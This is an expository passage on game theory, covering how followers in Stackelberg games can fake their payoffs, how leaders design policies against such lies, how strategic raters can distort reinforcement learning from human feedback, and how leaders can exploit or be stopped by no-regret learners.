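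The follower's misreporting can also fail because of ties. Suppose the leader gets 0 when he plays Left and 1 when he plays Right, whatever she plays, and he gains only when she plays Bottom and he plays Left. He must claim that Left is always his best response, because otherwise she would choose a strategy that makes him play Right. But then she is indifferent between Top and Bottom, and he can't influence which she picks. Birmpas and colleagues proved that such cases are exceptional. If the leader has a single best action against each follower action, he can find false payoffs that leave her only one optimal choice and bring him as close as he likes to the most he could get if she broke ties in his favour.

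### Which outcomes a follower can induce

An outcome here is a pair $(x,j)$, the leader's mixed strategy and the follower's action. It is *inducible* if some false payoffs make it a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. The condition for this depends only on the leader's *maximin* payoff, the most she can guarantee herself even if the follower tries to hurt her:

$$M = \max_y \min_\ell u_L(y,\ell).$$

Birmpas and colleagues proved that $(x,j)$ is inducible if and only if $u_L(x,j) \ge M$.

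The condition is necessary because if the outcome gave the leader less than $M$, she could do better by committing to her maximin strategy, whatever payoffs the follower claimed to have.

This condition might also be sufficient, because the follower could respond to $x$ with $j$ and to every other strategy with whatever hurts the leader most. No other strategy would give her more than $M$, so $x$ would be optimal. But this behaviour could reveal that he is faking. Under any fixed payoffs, an action that is the best response to two strategies is also the best response to every mixture of the two, and his threats needn't follow that pattern. He needs false payoffs whose best responses include threats strong enough to make $x$ optimal.

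There is a simple construction when the leader can't guarantee herself more than $u_L(x,j)$ against a follower who never plays $j$. For every action $\ell$ other than $j$, the follower claims the exact opposite of the leader's payoff, $-u_L(y,\ell)$. Let $k$ be the action other than $j$ that is worst for her when she plays $x$. For $j$ itself he claims

$$\tilde u_F(y,j) = -u_L(y,k) + u_L(x,j) - u_L(y,j).$$

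At $y = x$ the last two terms cancel, and $j$ ties with $k$ as the follower's best response. If he responds to some other strategy $y$ with $j$, then $j$ must seem at least as good to him as $k$, which requires $u_L(y,j) \le u_L(x,j)$. If he responds with another action, he picks the one that is worst for the leader, which by assumption leaves her with at most $u_L(x,j)$. So she can't improve on $x$.

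In the example, the follower wants the leader to play Bottom and wants to respond with Left. Under the construction, he claims that Right is worth 0 and Left is worth $-x$. Each payoff is 1 lower than in the first lie, which leaves his responses unchanged. Birmpas and colleagues show that in the remaining cases he can still find suitable payoffs by ignoring some of his actions and giving more weight to the last two terms.

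The follower can therefore find his best lie with the same tool that the leader uses. For each action $j$, he solves

$$\max_x u_F(x,j) \quad\text{subject to}\quad u_L(x,j) \ge M,$$

and picks the best result. This takes polynomial time, as does working out the payoffs to claim. His honest outcome always satisfies the constraint, so the best lie never leaves him worse off, apart from the cost of pretending while she learns.

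In the earlier Stackelberg game, where the leader chooses Up or Down, her maximin payoff is 1. Honest play gives her 2.5 and the follower 0.5. The follower can instead induce Down and Right, which gives her 2 and him 1, the most he can get in that game.

Some lies help both players. In a prisoner's dilemma, suppose each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. An honest follower always defects, so the leader defects too. If the follower claims that mutual cooperation is worth 0 to him, cooperating becomes a best response when the leader is certain to cooperate. She then commits to cooperating, and as long as he acts as if his claim were true, both get −1 instead of −2. Gan and colleagues use this game to show that deception can benefit the leader, but in their version the follower claims a payoff of 1. That claim helps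 both players only if the leader can't randomise. If she can, she will cooperate just half the time, and he will get −2 on average, the same as if he had been honest.

### Deception in games with several moves

Many interactions are sequences of moves, which theorists draw as a tree. Chen and colleagues work with the tree directly, because a table listing every complete plan for each player can be exponentially larger.

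If the leader must commit to a definite action at each of her turns, the follower can again induce an ending exactly when it gives her at least her maximin payoff. He can calculate that payoff by backward induction, then choose his favourite among the endings that meet the condition. This takes time proportional to the size of the tree.

When the leader can randomise, her maximin payoff is no longer enough to determine which outcomes the follower can induce by faking his preferences. Suppose she moves first. If she goes left, the follower chooses between an ending worth 10 to her and one worth 4. If she goes right, the game ends and she gets 6, which is her maximin payoff. The follower would like her to go each way half the time, and he would choose the ending worth 10 whenever she went left. This would give her 8 on average, but he can't induce it. In a game tree he chooses only after she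 has gone left, so his choice can't depend on how often she does so. If he claimed to prefer the ending worth 10, she would always go left. In a payoff table, he could claim to prefer that action only when she goes left at most half the time.

Chen and colleagues give the additional conditions for this case. For example, the leader will randomise between two branches only if both are worth the same to her. They prove that a follower can still find his best lie in polynomial time, and that he never does worse against a leader who can randomise than against one who can't.

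### The commitment as a direct mechanism

The follower reports his payoffs, in words or through his behaviour, and the leader computes her commitment from the report. This is a direct mechanism with one agent, and it isn't incentive compatible. By choosing his report, the follower in effect picks an outcome from a menu. If he can report any payoffs he likes, the menu contains every outcome that gives the leader at least $M$.

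The leader is like the seller who charged the buyer whatever he said the item was worth. She makes the best possible use of each report, which gives the follower a reason to misreport. The revelation principle suggests that she should choose in advance how she will respond to every possible report.

A follower can't gain by lying to a leader whose interests are directly opposed to his. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss, so the leader's best commitment gives her exactly $M$. Every outcome on the menu gives her at least $M$, so none can give him more than honesty would. Lying can help him only when the players have some interests in common, because her payoff can then exceed $M$ and a lie can reduce it.

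### Committing to a policy

Gan and colleagues let the leader commit to a *policy*, which specifies, for each type the follower might report, her strategy and the response she expects from him. In their example, a defender can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher is equally likely to be type A or type B, which differ in how much they gain from a successful attack.

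| Patrolled | Attacked | Defender | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against a type-A poacher, the defender does best by committing to patrol area 1 with probability 3/4. The poacher is then indifferent between the areas and attacks area 1, which gives her 0.5 and him 0. Against type B, she patrols each area half the time, the poacher attacks area 1, and both get 0. But if a type-A poacher acts like type B, she patrols as she would against type B, and he gets 1 instead of 0 from attacking area 1.

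The defender can deter this by changing how type B breaks his tie. She keeps the same patrols but requires anyone who reports type B to attack area 2. A real type-B poacher doesn't mind, because he gets 0 from either area. A type-A poacher who imitated him would now get −1/3, so he prefers to report his true type.

| | Against A | Against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She trusts the poacher and he is honest | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
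| She trusts the poacher and A imitates B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She uses her best single strategy for both types | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She uses the policy | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

Breaking ties in the leader's favour, as theorists usually assume, would be a mistake here. Without it, she gives up 0.005 against type B but gains 0.5 against type A.

The policy works only if a poacher who claims to be type B also behaves like type B. A type-A poacher would prefer to report type B and then attack area 1, which is the combination of lying and disobedience that Myerson's honesty and obedience condition rules out. If the defender can't prevent it, no policy gives her an average above 0. Type B can then claim to be type A and attack whichever area he likes. His gains are her losses, so she loses at least as much to him as she earns from type A. Gan and colleagues leave for future work the case where the follower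 stops pretending once the leader has finished learning, but they expect a policy would still do at least as well as the best single strategy.

Even when followers act consistently with the preferences they report, the leader's best policy is hard to approximate, as noted earlier. She can always guarantee $1/m$ of the best possible payoff against $m$ types by designing her policy for just one of them, but with 50 types that is only 2 per cent. Gan and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time method can guarantee much more unless NP-hard problems can be solved in polynomial time, whether or not she requires the policy to make honesty optimal. The problem becomes tractable if the number of types is small and fixed.

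As before, randomising over whole outcomes makes the problem tractable, provided that the leader requires honest reports, and it can earn her more. In another patrol example, the poacher is one of three equally likely types, and the first type always attacks the less protected area. If the policy names a single area for anyone who reports this type, one of the other two types gains by imitating him, and the defender earns at most 1/3 on average. If she patrols both areas evenly and randomly draws the one he should attack, neither of the other types wants to imitate him, and she earns 2/3.

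Whether accounting for deception is worthwhile depends on the game. Gan and colleagues constructed examples in which a leader who ignores deception loses almost everything. In their simulations of games with random payoffs, however, a leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually earned nearly as much as she would have from an honest one, perhaps because harmful and helpful lies tended to cancel out. Her losses grew with the number of possible follower types. If a follower can claim any payoffs instead of choosing from a known list of types, Birmpas and colleagues think that computing the best policy will be very hard.

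### A limit on manipulation

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, asked how much a leader loses if the follower can manipulate her only to a limited extent. The follower's type is a number, and the leader estimates it from noisy observations of his actions. He wants her estimate to be wrong. With one set of costs, for example, he wants her to believe that his type is three times its true value. To mislead her, he has to depart from his myopic best response, at a cost that rises with the square of the departure.

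They assume that the expected total of these squared departures over $T$ rounds, multiplied by a constant, is at most a budget $C_T$. They measure the leader's regret against what she would get if she knew his type and he responded myopically. Apart from constant factors, the best guarantee she can have is a regret of

$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T,\, T\}\}.$$

Over a million rounds, the logarithm is about 14, which is the leader's regret from learning on noisy data when nobody manipulates it. A manipulation budget of 1,000 raises her regret to around 1,000, or a thousandth per round. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so does her regret, and her average regret per round never falls to zero.

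No learning rule can avoid this, because a rule that distinguishes well between two similar types also rewards one for imitating the other. The leader can achieve the best possible rate with a simple rule that averages past observations after correcting for the effect of her own estimates, and she doesn't need to know the budget to use it. The theorem shows how her losses depend on the follower's restraint, but the budget is an assumption about his behavior that she can't impose.

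A little manipulation can even help a leader who uses a poor learning rule. In one example, her estimate of the follower's type averages only 46 per cent of its true value. He wants a higher estimate, so a little manipulation moves it closer to the truth and lowers her regret. With a larger manipulation budget, his distorted actions harm her more than the better estimate helps.

### People who rate a language model's answers

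Developers of language models often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers to the same question and say which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to estimate a *reward function* that scores answers, then train the model to give answers with high scores. The raters are in the position of the follower, since the developers use their comparisons to decide what the model will do.

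Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse $k$ raters who each want the model to suit their own tastes. The developers want to maximise the raters' average reward. They assume that a rater who gives answers a and b the rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ will choose a with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

A rater only says which answer is better, but under this formula she can exaggerate how much better it is. If she values b at 1 more than a, she would choose b in about 73 per cent of such comparisons if she rated honestly. If she chooses it in 95 per cent, the developers will conclude that the difference is 3. Suppose two raters prefer a by 1 and a third prefers b by 1. With honest ratings, a has the higher total, but if the third rater exaggerates her preference to 3, b wins by 1. The same problem arises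 in a public decision without payments.

Two existing methods for raters with different tastes can be manipulated. One maximises the average reward and the other maximises the reward of the worst-off rater. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under the first method, a single strategic rater among $k$ can destroy nearly all of the achievable average reward in the worst case. In their example, she disagrees strongly with everyone else and pretends to care a lot about a feature of the answers that no one actually cares about. Some researchers have proposed paying raters according to rules like the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

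Without payments, a strategyproof method can be just as bad. They prove that in the worst case, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average reward, however many comparisons it uses. The proof treats the answers as candidates in an election and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, so the method must follow one rater or choose between two fixed answers. Suppose each of 100 raters has a favorite answer worth 1 to her and nothing to the others, and a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. If the model follows one rater, even one chosen at random, the average reward is 0.01 instead of 0.99.

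Better results are possible if the developers can separately adjust each feature of the answers, such as detail or formality. Each rater then has a weight for each feature, positive if she wants more of it and negative if she wants less. To maximise the average reward, the developers push each feature as far as possible, up if its total weight across raters is positive and down if it is negative.

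If raters could change the direction of their choices but not how strong their preferences appear, this rule would be strategyproof. Raters would vote for more or less of each feature, each with a fixed number of votes, so a rater who voted against her own preference could only hurt herself. The manipulation in the example with three raters works only because the third rater can change how strong her preference appears.

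Kleine Buening and colleagues allow raters to change both, and replace the total with a median because it resists exaggeration, as the median rule does. If three raters have weights of 1, 1 and −1 for detail, the median is 1, and it stays 1 if the third rater claims −3. The true weights are uncertain because each rater makes a limited number of comparisons. Their method, the *pessimistic median*, therefore estimates a range of plausible weights for each rater and finds the medians these ranges allow. It then chooses the behaviour with the highest worst-case score across those medians.

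Because of this uncertainty, the method is only approximately strategyproof. With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{d/n}$, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the possible gain. That gain also depends on how well her comparisons cover everything the model might do. If they cover only the kinds of answer that the best model would give, she may still have a reason to lie.

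Under further assumptions, the loss in average reward compared with the best possible model is at most about

$$\sqrt{d/k} + k\sqrt{d/n},$$

where the second term also has a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model's behaviour. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many raters, each would have to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

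The further assumptions are needed because taking the median gives strong preferences no extra influence, even when they are sincere. If the third rater's true weight for detail is −3, adding up honest weights would give her the shorter answers she wants, but taking the median still gives the result preferred by the two raters who care a third as much.

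## Exploiting a follower who learns, from 2018

If a follower always plays his best response to the leader's commitment, she can't earn more than her Stackelberg value. She can earn more when they play the game many times and he learns from experience, even if he learns well. Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, presented at a conference in 2018, found this for a seller whose buyer learns how to bid. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, found it for ordinary games without private information.

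In these models the leader knows both players' payoffs and roughly how the follower learns. She makes no commitment and may change her strategy in every round. Many real followers resemble the learners in these models, since advertisers often leave their bidding to software. Braverman and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft's search engine Bing in which most bidders behaved much like these learners.

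### Learning without regret

Suppose the game lasts $T$ rounds, and in round $t$ the leader plays $a_t$ and the follower plays $b_t$. His *regret* is how much more he would have earned by playing the best single action throughout:

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(u_F(a_t,b) - u_F(a_t,b_t)\big).$$

A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per round shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, whatever the leader does.

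The obvious way for a follower to learn is to play the action that would have earned the most so far. An opponent who can predict the follower's choice may be able to set the reward for that action to 0 and the reward for every other action to 1. The follower then earns nothing, while playing some single action every time would have earned at least half the maximum. The same method defeats every learning rule that doesn't randomise.

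The *exponential-weights* algorithm randomises in favour of actions with good records. Let $U_a$ be the total that action $a$ would have earned so far, and suppose payoffs lie between 0 and $h$. The learner plays $a$ with probability

$$\frac{(1+\eta)^{U_a/h}}{\sum_{b}(1+\eta)^{U_b/h}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta = 1$ and $h = 1$, each payoff of 1 doubles an action's weight. An action that would have succeeded three times then has weight 8, one that would have succeeded once has weight 2, and he plays the first with probability 0.8. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, shows that with $k$ actions and a suitable learning rate, the average regret is at most $2h\sqrt{(\ln k)/T}$. With three actions, 10,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, that is about 0.02 per round.

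A leader can earn about her Stackelberg value from a no-regret learner by playing her Stackelberg strategy in every round, adjusted slightly to break any tie. The learner will then play his best response in nearly all rounds, because anything else would build up regret. Deng and colleagues prove this for every no-regret learner, provided that none of his actions is redundant. An action is redundant if some mixture of the others always does at least as well. Hartline calls a learning algorithm *manipulable* if there is a game in which a leader can earn more per round than her Stackelberg value, by an amount that doesn't shrink to zero.

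### A game with three actions

Hartline presents a version of the game that Deng and colleagues used. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's. Hartline writes the learner's payoff from Up and Left as a small number $\varepsilon$, which is 0.1 here.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, but the learner's best response to Down is Mid. Suppose she commits to playing Up with probability $p$. If $p$ is below ½, he plays Mid and she gets −2. If $p$ is between ½ and 10/11, he plays Right and she gets $2 - 4p$, which is at most 0. If $p$ is above 10/11, he plays Left and she gets 0. Her Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

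Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds. She plays Up for the first 500 and Down for the rest, and he always plays the action that would have earned him the most in total so far. The table shows these totals at the end of each phase.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Left | Mid | Right | Leader earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 50 | −500 | 0 | 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −450 | 0 | 0 |
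| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | −450 | 0 | 0 | 900 |

When the leader switches to Down, Mid immediately becomes the learner's best response. But Mid's total fell by 500 in the first phase and takes another 500 rounds to recover. Left loses its small lead after 50 rounds, so Right has the highest total for the last 450, and the leader earns 2 in each of them. Her average is 0.9 per round and approaches 1 as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller.

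The leader's gain depends on timing. If she went on playing Down for another 450 rounds, Mid would have the best record and she would lose all 900. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) reports a related finding about contracts with a learning agent, where the principal's gain over a fixed contract is smaller if she doesn't know when the interaction will end.

The plan works against any *mean-based* learner, a class that Braverman and colleagues introduced. A learner is $\gamma$-mean-based if he plays an action with probability at most $\gamma$ whenever its total payoff so far is more than $\gamma T$ behind another's. He is mean-based if $\gamma$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Exponential weights and several other standard algorithms are mean-based.

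A follower using exponential weights switches between actions gradually, so the leader needs many rounds to exploit it. With a learning rate tuned for 1,000 rounds, Left's lead of 50 makes the follower only about twice as likely to play Left as Right, and the leader earns much less than 900. With a million rounds, the lead is 50,000, and the follower is more than a hundred billion times as likely to play Left as Right.

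### Why swap regret stops the leader

The learner in this game ends with no regret. He earns 50 in the first phase, loses it in the second and earns nothing in the third, for a total of 0. Playing Mid or Right throughout would also have earned him 0. His mistake is visible only when the rounds in which he played Right are considered separately. The leader played Down in all of those rounds, so playing Mid in them would have earned the learner 450 more.

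*Swap regret* measures this kind of mistake. It is how much more he would have earned by replacing each action, wherever he played it, with the best substitute for it:

$$\max_\pi \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(u_F(a_t,\pi(b_t)) - u_F(a_t,b_t)\big),$$

where $\pi$ assigns a substitute to each action. Here it is 450, or 0.45 per round.

Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't earn more than about her Stackelberg value $V$ per round from a follower whose average swap regret vanishes. Hartline's version of the proof groups the rounds by the follower's action. Let $\beta_b$ be the share of rounds in which he plays $b$, $x^b$ the leader's average strategy in those rounds, and $\rho_b$ the average amount per round he would have gained by playing the best substitute for $b$.

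If $\rho_b = 0$, then $b$ is a best response to $x^b$. The leader could have obtained the same average payoff by committing to $x^b$ with ties broken in her favour, so it is at most $V$. If $\rho_b$ is positive, $b$ is only within $\rho_b$ of a best response, and she may earn more. The most she can earn is then the solution of a linear program in which $\rho_b$ appears only as a limit in the constraints. It follows that her payoff in those rounds is at most $V + C\rho_b$, where the constant $C$ depends only on the game. Her average payoff over the whole game is therefore at most

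$$\sum_b \beta_b (V + C\rho_b) = V + Cr,$$

where $r = \sum_b \beta_b\rho_b$ is his average swap regret. As $r$ shrinks to zero, so does her advantage.

Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with vanishing swap regret. The learner runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, and each copy covers the rounds in which he plays its action. Suppose there are two actions. Copy 1 gives action 1 probability 0.9, and copy 2 gives it probability 0.3. The learner follows copy 1 with probability 0.75 and copy 2 with probability 0.25. He plays action 1 with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.75$, so he plays each action as often as he follows its copy. He has low swap regret if every copy has low regret.

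In the three-action game, such a learner starts a new record when he switches to Right. The leader is playing Down by then, so the new record soon favours Mid, and her plan fails.

With only two actions, low ordinary regret is enough to protect the learner, which is why the example needed three. The possible substitutions are always playing action 1, always playing action 2, or swapping the two. Swapping gains exactly the sum of what the other two substitutions gain, so if neither of those gains much, swapping doesn't either.

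### How long the protection takes

The constant $C$ can be very large, as another of Hartline's examples shows.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 0, ε |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The leader earns something only when she plays Up and the learner plays Left. But he prefers Right if there is any chance that she plays Up, so her Stackelberg value is 0. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and he always plays Left while she plays Up half the time. She earns 0.5 per round, and his swap regret is only 0.005 per round. In general, an average swap regret of $r$ lets her earn up to $r/\varepsilon$, so $C = 100$.

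His average swap regret must be at most 0.001 to guarantee that she earns no more than 0.1 per round. Hartline gives a bound of $2h\sqrt{(k\ln k)/T}$ for a good algorithm. If the learner sets his algorithm for payoffs between 0 and 1, because he didn't know in advance how little was at stake, the bound falls to 0.001 only after about 5.5 million rounds. If $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, about 55,000 rounds would be enough. The guarantee takes longest to protect him when his mistakes barely reduce his own payoff, even though those mistakes may still be worth a lot to the leader.

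### Selling to a buyer who learns

Braverman and colleagues study a seller who offers the same buyer one item in each round. In their example, he values the item at ¼ half the time, ½ a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so his average value is ½. If he always responded optimally, the seller's best mechanism would be a fixed price, which earns her at most ¼ per round.

The buyer instead uses a mean-based algorithm and keeps a separate record for each value he might have. The seller lets him bid 0, which gets him nothing, or 1, which gets him the item. Suppose there are 1,200 rounds, and a bid of 1 costs nothing in the first 600 and 1 in each round after that.

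| Buyer's value | Gain per round while free | Loss per round at a price of 1 | Stops bidding 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¼ | ¾ | After round 800 |
| ½ | ½ | ½ | Never, since his gains last until the end |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

In rounds 601 to 800 the buyer always buys, and the seller earns 200. In the last 400 rounds he buys only when his value is ½ or 1, which is half the time, and she earns another 200. She earns 400 in total, compared with 300 from the best fixed price.

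With more possible bids, the seller can arrange the free and expensive periods to get the buyer to buy in every round and end with almost no net gain. Braverman and colleagues proved that this lets her take nearly the whole value of the items, which is 600 in the example. The same auction works for any distribution of the buyer's values, so she doesn't need to know it.

Braverman and colleagues defend the buyer's willingness to keep paying 1 for something worth ½ to him, which may seem foolish. They argue that he doesn't know the seller's plan, so he can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly.

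A buyer can partly protect himself by never bidding more than his value. The seller can still beat the fixed price by gradually lowering her minimum. Suppose a bid of ½ always wins and costs ½, while a bid of ¼ loses for the first 400 rounds and then wins at a cost of ¼. When his value is ½, he bids ½ at first, then switches to ¼, and pays ⅓ on average. When his value is 1, bidding ½ builds up such a lead in the early rounds that ¼ catches up only in the last round, so he pays ½ throughout. The seller earns 350 in all.

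Under a truthful mechanism, a buyer with value 1 would never pay ½ for something he could get for ⅓ by claiming a value of ½. Let $x_i$ be the share of rounds in which a buyer with value $v_i$ gets the item, and $u_i$ his average payoff. Truthfulness requires

$$u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)x_j + u_j$$

for every other value $v_j$, because someone who imitates $v_j$ gets that buyer's payoff plus the extra value of the items. If the buyer has no regret and never overbids, he is sure only of

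$$u_i \ge (v_i - v_j)x_j$$

for every lower value $v_j$. In the example, the payoff of a buyer with value 1 is ½, which just satisfies the weaker condition. Truthfulness would require ½ + ⅙ = ⅔. He could get that much by switching bids when a buyer with value ½ does. But regret compares him only with someone who makes the same bid in every round, and either bid would earn him ½.

### When the learner's type is private

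Vanishing swap regret isn't enough to protect this buyer. In the auction with bids of 0 and 1, he has no swap regret at any value, yet the seller earns a third more than the best fixed price would earn. When his value is ½, he bids 1 in every round and breaks even, and bidding 0 would have earned him the same. When his value is ¼, his bids of 1 also break even, and after he stops bidding 1, continuing would only have lost him money.

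In the rounds when his value was ½, he would have averaged ⅙ per round instead of nothing if he had acted as though it were ¼ and stopped after round 800. Braverman and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that also has no regret relative to acting as though his value were lower. They proved that no seller can earn more from a buyer who uses it than the best fixed price would, apart from an amount per round that shrinks to zero. The proof works because the buyer's average purchases and payments must satisfy the same conditions as those in a truthful auction.

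Hartline notes that other games with private types also need a more sophisticated notion of swap regret, and cites Mansour and colleagues (2022), Rubinstein and Zhao (2024), and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues (2025). Games with several moves need a stronger condition too.

### What kind of guarantee this is

Low swap regret is a form of obedience, Myerson's condition that nobody should want to disobey a mediator. Here the mediator is the follower's own algorithm. Suppose someone picks a past round at random and tells the follower only which action he played in it. If he has no swap regret, he has no reason to prefer a different action. The extra condition in Braverman and colleagues' algorithm corresponds to honesty, because the buyer doesn't wish he had acted as though he had another value.

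Strategyproofness is a property of a rule and holds exactly from the first use, whereas vanishing swap regret is a property of how one player learns, in a game that may not have been designed for his benefit. It limits his losses from responding poorly, but only on average over many rounds.

Having no swap regret also doesn't protect the follower from the leader's influence. She can still earn her Stackelberg value, even if her commitment leaves him worse off than a Nash equilibrium would. Swap regret is measured with her moves held fixed, although she might have moved differently against a different learner, so a follower with no swap regret may still be able to earn more by faking his preferences. Under a strategyproof rule, by contrast, an agent can't gain by misreporting, even though her report affects the outcome.

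### Contracts and persuasion with a learning agent

*Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent* (Lin and Chen, 2024) extends these results to contracts and persuasion. The agent has no private information, but the principal may have some. Let $U^*$ be what the principal could earn by committing to a strategy against an agent who responds optimally, and let $\delta$ be the agent's average regret. By using the same strategy in every round, she can earn at least $U^*$ minus an amount proportional to $\sqrt\delta$. If $\delta$ is instead his average swap regret, she can earn at most $U^*$ plus an amount proportional to $\delta$. When $\delta$ is 0.0001, her possible loss is on the order of 0.01 and her possible gain on the order of 0.0001.

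The earlier game with Up and Down shows where the square root comes from. The leader does best there by playing Down with probability ½, which leaves the follower indifferent. If she plays it with probability $\tfrac12 + m$ to break the tie, she gives up $m$ per round, and each time he wrongly plays Left he loses $2m$ on average. With an average regret of $\delta$, he can therefore make this mistake in up to a share $\delta/(2m)$ of rounds, and each mistake costs her 2. Her total loss is at most

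$$m + \frac{\delta}{m},$$

which is smallest when $m = \sqrt\delta$. A smaller margin costs her less but leaves him freer to make mistakes. Lin and Chen prove that in some persuasion problems no strategy, even one that changes over time, can guarantee a smaller order of loss.

The upper limit applies to the prosecutor and the judge. If the judge learns from experience how to treat each kind of evidence and her swap regret vanishes, the prosecutor can't get more convictions than he would by committing to his best investigation, even though he sees facts that she doesn't. Lin and Chen also construct a persuasion problem in which the sender does much better against a mean-based learner than he would by committing.

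### Followers who explore by optimism

A follower who sees only the payoff of the action he played has to experiment with the others. The popular *UCB* algorithm, short for upper confidence bound, plays the action with the highest value of

$$\text{average payoff so far} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times he has played the action by round $t$ and $c$ sets how much he explores. The second term favours actions he has rarely tried. UCB has low regret when each action's payoffs come from a fixed distribution, but it doesn't randomise, so it has no such guarantee against a leader who changes her behaviour.

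Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş (2026), in *Optimism as a Vulnerability*, describe an attack in two phases. The leader first gives the follower high rewards for one action, then switches to a strategy that exploits the follower while he keeps playing it. They prove that the leader gets more than the Stackelberg value if the follower keeps playing that action long enough to make up for what the leader gave up in the first phase.

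In the test game, action A gives the follower 1 per round for about 1,000 rounds, while the leader earns nothing. She then switches, so that A gives him 0.45 and B would give him 0.55, and she earns 1 whenever he plays A. He has tried B only once, when it gave him nothing, and he stays with A for about 3,500 more rounds.

The attack doesn't beat the Stackelberg value in this game, though. By mixing her two actions, the leader could earn 10/11, or about 0.91, in every round. The trap gains her only 0.09 per round over that, or about 320 in total, while she loses about 910 in the first phase. In a simulation of 200,000 rounds, a leader who set the trap and then returned to her Stackelberg strategy averaged 0.75 per round, compared with 0.48 for one who played that strategy throughout. But the Stackelberg strategy leaves the follower indifferent between A and B, and without the attack he chose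 B about half the time. The leader could have broken the tie with a smaller loss by rewarding A slightly more often.

In games with random payoffs, the leader earned only about a fifth as much from the attack as from Stackelberg play. A follower who restarted his records after a sudden drop in payoffs escaped the trap within three rounds. The theorem identifies a real weakness, but these experiments don't show that leaders can often profit from it.

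### The limits of exploitation

When the players' interests are directly opposed, ordinary regret is enough to protect the learner, because everything the leader gains above the value of the game comes at the learner's expense, though she can still gain a little. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis give the example of a goalkeeper who learns which way to dive, and who saves every shot on the side he chooses and no others. If he uses exponential weights and the kicker alternates between left and right, he leans slightly towards left after each kick to the left, just before she kicks to the right. If his learning rate is tuned for 10,000 kicks, she scores about 5,010 goals instead of 5,000.

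Gains of this kind can grow in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so they vanish as a share of the total. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis find that, under certain conditions, a leader who knows the learner's algorithm can still gain at this rate when the learner's information contains random errors.

In other games, the leader faces a planning problem. Deng and colleagues describe a mean-based learner's state by the total that each of his actions would have earned so far. Each of the leader's moves changes these totals, and the highest total determines the learner's response, so she has to find the most profitable path through the possible states. They left open how to compute this path.

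Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, prove that it is NP-hard in general for a leader to get within a certain fixed amount per round of the best achievable payoff, even if she knows the learner's algorithm exactly and may randomise. The result covers a wide class of mean-based learners. The problem is easy when the two players' interests are directly opposed. The leader can play her best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round, which earns her at least the value of the game each time, and the learner's regret limits how much more any other plan could earn.

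The hardness result concerns near-optimal plans in games with many actions. It does little to protect a learner in a small game, since the leader with three columns to consider and the seller with two bids both beat the Stackelberg value by changing their behaviour just once.
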